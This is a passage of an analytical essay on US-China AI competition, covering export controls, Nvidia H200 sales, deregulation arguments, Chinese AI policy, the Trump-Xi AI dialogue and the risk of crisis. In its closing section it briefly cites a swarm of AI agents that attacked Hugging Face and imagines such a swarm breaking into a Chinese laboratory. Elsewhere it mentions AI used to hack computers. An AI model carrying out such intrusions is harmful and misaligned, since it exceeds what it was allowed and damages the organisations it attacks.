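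Transformer suggests that the controls had a further motive, as some officials believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. It cites a WIRED report that traces the controls to three people: Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford; Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic; and Ben Buchanan. But people's careers are weak evidence of why they wrote a rule. Transformer also says that key officials grew increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls.

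Fear of AGI may better explain Biden's later rules. In January 2025, days before he left office, his administration limited chip exports to most of the world and restricted exports of the most capable closed models. Donald Trump's administration dropped these rules in May.

Even a strict control can be motivated by different beliefs about AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that people who find a race to superintelligence fanciful, but want their country to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology, will support at least some of the same policies as people who want to win that race. For example, an official whose only fear was better Chinese missiles could have signed the 2022 controls.

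The Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer. That was fast growth, but less than half of the fivefold increase NSCAI wanted, and the 2024 request was only about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's total. The same share of the economy that the Manhattan Project took at its peak would have been well over $100 billion in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems, but that figure includes the vehicles as well as their software, and the war in Ukraine had given every army a reason to buy drones.

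A government that believed in a decisive race might still spend little on AI itself, because American companies were already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Small government budgets are therefore evidence against a Manhattan Project for AI, but not against officials' belief in a decisive race.

### "China" as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the added speed helps national security more than the lost oversight harms it.

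Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, so a few months of extra speed would not create a durable lead. This is a good argument unless AI begins to improve itself quickly. He also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, which is only loosely comparable.

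The appeal to China is also odd because China regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules protect the Communist Party at least as much as users, but companies still need time to comply. If regulation slows companies down, it should slow Chinese companies too, which gives American lobbyists less reason to worry.

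Politicians and lobbyists have often used the argument, with mixed results. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety-testing bill that Andreessen Horowitz said on its website would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He said the bill singled out the largest models whether or not they were being used for something risky. The campaign about China may have made the veto easier, but he did not base his decision on it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

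The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's main executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same (quoted in Transformer). R1 can't have caused the decision, since the promise came months earlier, so in this case China was a justification added after the policy.

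In December 2025, after the Senate had dropped the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, citing a race with adversaries for supremacy. Companies and investors have put money into elections. Transformer reports that a campaign group launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

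Talk of a race gave opponents of regulation a useful argument, but it did not decide the outcome by itself. Most of these opponents, both politicians and companies, had other reasons to dislike the rules. When Trump refused to slow AI down in September 2026, he again cited the US lead over China, though he had favoured light regulation long before anyone proposed a slowdown.

### Selling chips to the rival

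Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, allowing them to buy better chips than before. Three days later, he signed the order against state AI laws, telling states that they must not hold back American companies in the race with China.

The US government was to take 25 percent of the proceeds from Nvidia's H200 chip sales to China. The chips had to pass through the United States so that it could collect the money as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports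 to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Much of the delay came from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, with about as much raw computing power as Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger.

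Rendall and colleagues treat the H200 decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Simple arithmetic supports them. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million. An official who thought that losing the AI race would cost America a year's output, about $30 trillion, should accept an increase of no more than 0.002 percentage points in China's chance of winning in return for $600 million. Anyone who expected the winner to dominate the loser would put the cost much higher.

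The calculation assumes that selling chips helps China win. Sacks thought the opposite, because he expected sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Beijing's response suggests that Chinese officials saw this as a danger. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The sales are therefore good evidence that Trump did not expect a race to AGI to end soon and settle everything, but they are compatible with a belief in a long contest over whose technology the world uses.

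Trump also wanted good relations with Beijing. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to stop Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Trump would probably have been less calm about the delay if he had thought the winner would take all.

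Members of Congress have often been stricter than the president. The House passed a bill to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and senators proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. Because the president, his cabinet and Congress disagree about what to sell China, it makes little sense to speak of a single American view of the prize.

### A stricter rule and a voluntary accord

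On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from using advanced American chips to train advanced models, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials put it into effect at once, without the usual period for public comment.

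This looks more like how a government would act if it feared losing a race. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, though Nvidia said that orders from other customers would make up the difference. But the timing suggests that a scandal prompted the rule more than a new view of AGI did. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, amid scrutiny of his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed.

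Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China a day after the rule appeared. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, which meant the American government continued to allow the sales, though neither Nvidia nor Beijing seemed to want them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, also fits awkwardly with the idea of a race without limits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The task force is due to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January 2027.

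The accord is weaker evidence than the chip sales because it is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast anyone may build AI. Audits may also help a country that wants to win, since a company that loses control of its models, or lets spies steal them, loses its lead. The accord does show that Trump, as he said at the time, was not rejecting every safeguard when he refused to slow down.

### Is the race an American story?

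Ó hÉigeartaigh's main claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* is that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes, and he finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story. He denies that China has been trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else, but not that the two countries compete over AI.

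Chinese spending mostly supports his view. The AI company Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by the spring of 2026, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, as Transformer points out. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry in January 2025, but this was financing spread over five years and many kinds of company, including robot makers.

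Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, though. American controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, which limited how much they could spend. Some worked hard to get around the controls. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. These companies are clearly trying to keep up with the best American models, even if their government has no plan to dominate the world.

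Transformer also considers centralised computing power necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI, and points out that Beijing has made no concerted move towards it. This is evidence against the existence of a Chinese Manhattan Project. But Washington hasn't centralised computing either, so the same test would show that America is not racing. The difference is that American companies have assembled enormous amounts of computing power themselves.

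The test also assumes that AGI would come from training ever larger models, which several prominent Chinese scientists doubt. Zhu Songchun, who leads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. A government that took his advice might pursue AGI with robots and small laboratories, and an analyst who looked only for giant data centres would miss the effort.

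Secrecy is another possible sign of a race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, and they noted that AI development had nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have released many of their best models for anyone to download, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw them as decisive weapons. This may be changing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that in early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips.

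In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and does not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Beijing would probably not leave such large gaps if it expected these technologies to decide who ruled the world, but the controls would give it a tool that it could tighten quickly.

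The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Alibaba. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. He described three stages in which AI would learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally surpass them. American executives say much the same about the technology. But Wu did not describe beating America, and he was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud computing customers. The state has not adopted his roadmap. In an article in the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which enriched many countries.

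Judging by public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right about the Chinese government but less right about Chinese companies. Some of these companies want to build superintelligence, though none of the evidence suggests that they expect it to give China lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold.

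### What prompted each change in China

If American talk were driving Chinese policy, changes in that policy should follow American speeches more closely than they follow chip controls or China's own earlier plans. The table lists the main changes by date.

| Change in China | What came before it | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan, July 2017 | Victories by DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the best human players of the board game Go | Alarm at a foreign achievement, and existing industrial plans |
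| Third national chip fund, May 2024 | Chip controls in 2022 and 2023, and earlier funds in 2014 and 2019 | China's own plans, probably enlarged because of the controls |
| Bank of China's financing plan, January 2025 | OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, announced days earlier | China's own plans, perhaps with an eye on Stargate |
| Pressure on companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip, August 2025 | Years of controls, and a remark by Lutnick in July | Controls and American words |
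| Alibaba's roadmap, September 2025 | Progress by American and Chinese competitors | Commercial competition |
| Limits on H200 imports, 2026 | Repeated changes in American chip policy | Controls, and plans for self-reliance |
| Draft AI export controls, October 2026 | American controls, and China's own earlier lists of restricted technologies | Imitation of American controls, and China's own plans |

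Beijing published its 2017 plan before Putin's lesson for schoolchildren and before most American politicians spoke of an AI race, which makes the plan the clearest evidence against the idea that American talk started the competition. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that year that AlphaGo had been a kind of Sputnik moment for China. A demonstration of the technology had impressed officials, as Sputnik once impressed Americans.

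The best evidence that rhetoric can affect policy comes from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that America was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported the next month that senior Chinese leaders had found this insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Lutnick's remarks seem to have changed Chinese policy within weeks, although Chinese officials also had other reasons, including claims that the chips might contain hidden means of tracking or disabling them.

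Lutnick was boasting about dependence, not world domination, and Beijing responded by favouring its own chipmakers. This intensified the contest over chips but did not obviously bring China closer to a race for AGI. It could do so in the long run, since a country with plenty of its own chips would find it easier to start such a race.

American talk may also have weakened the position of people in China who want safeguards. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails (Transformer). This is one person's remark, and Chinese rule-making did not stop. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect that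 September, and in October the legislature added passages on AI risks to the country's cybersecurity law. Limits on the most capable models would be the hardest safeguards to defend in a race, and no public record shows whether Chinese officials considered such limits and then dropped them.

Americans have also responded to what China published and built. American fears of losing an AI race emerged after China's 2017 plan, Kendler cited China's goal for 2030 when announcing the chip controls, and DeepSeek's R1 gave American opponents of regulation a new argument. The evidence that Beijing's plans and products changed American policy is at least as good as the evidence that American speeches changed Chinese policy.

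### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not lead to regular meetings. Talks resumed in 2026. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. Bessent called the meeting very successful (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Chinese side described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive (Zhang, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

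Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). If Chinese officials know that the term now means all AI, they are less likely to misread an American statement that contains it.

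The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in which Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models and try to avoid misunderstandings, while continuing to compete. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

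Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is narrower and would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the attack.

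Either version goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither limits how capable AI may become or how quickly anyone may build it. Bessent said the new agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. Two governments that each thought the winner would take all could sign such an agreement without giving up anything in the race, so it is weak evidence that either side thinks the prize is small. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

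### No military crisis so far

No military crisis over AI between the United States and China had become public by early December 2026. Neither government had openly attacked the other's AI programme or threatened war to stop it. The known hostile acts included smuggling chips, stealing trade secrets and using AI to hack into computers. Those who steal a rival's secrets want its research to continue, at least while there is more to steal.

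Secret sabotage is harder to rule out. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Someone could have interfered with a data centre in a similar way without the public, or even the victim, knowing.

The peaceful record is weak evidence of how either government would behave in a crisis. Leaders may have held back because they think the prize is small, because they don't expect AGI soon, or because they fear nuclear retaliation, which could restrain them even if they thought the winner would take all. Export controls and budgets can be evidence of what officials will give up for an advantage in peacetime, but not of what they would risk if they thought a rival was weeks away from a decisive lead.

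Different beliefs about the stakes could make such a moment more dangerous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes another passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed vastly about how destructive the weapons were. A Chinese government that saw AI as something like electricity might not realise that an ordinary upgrade to its data centres looked to Washington like a bid for supremacy.

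These beliefs could also affect how governments respond to an accident, before any deliberate attack occurs. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese laboratory, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the break-in was a mistake or sabotage. Those who had heard for years that America would do whatever it took to win would find sabotage easier to believe. A warning from Washington would help only if they trusted it.
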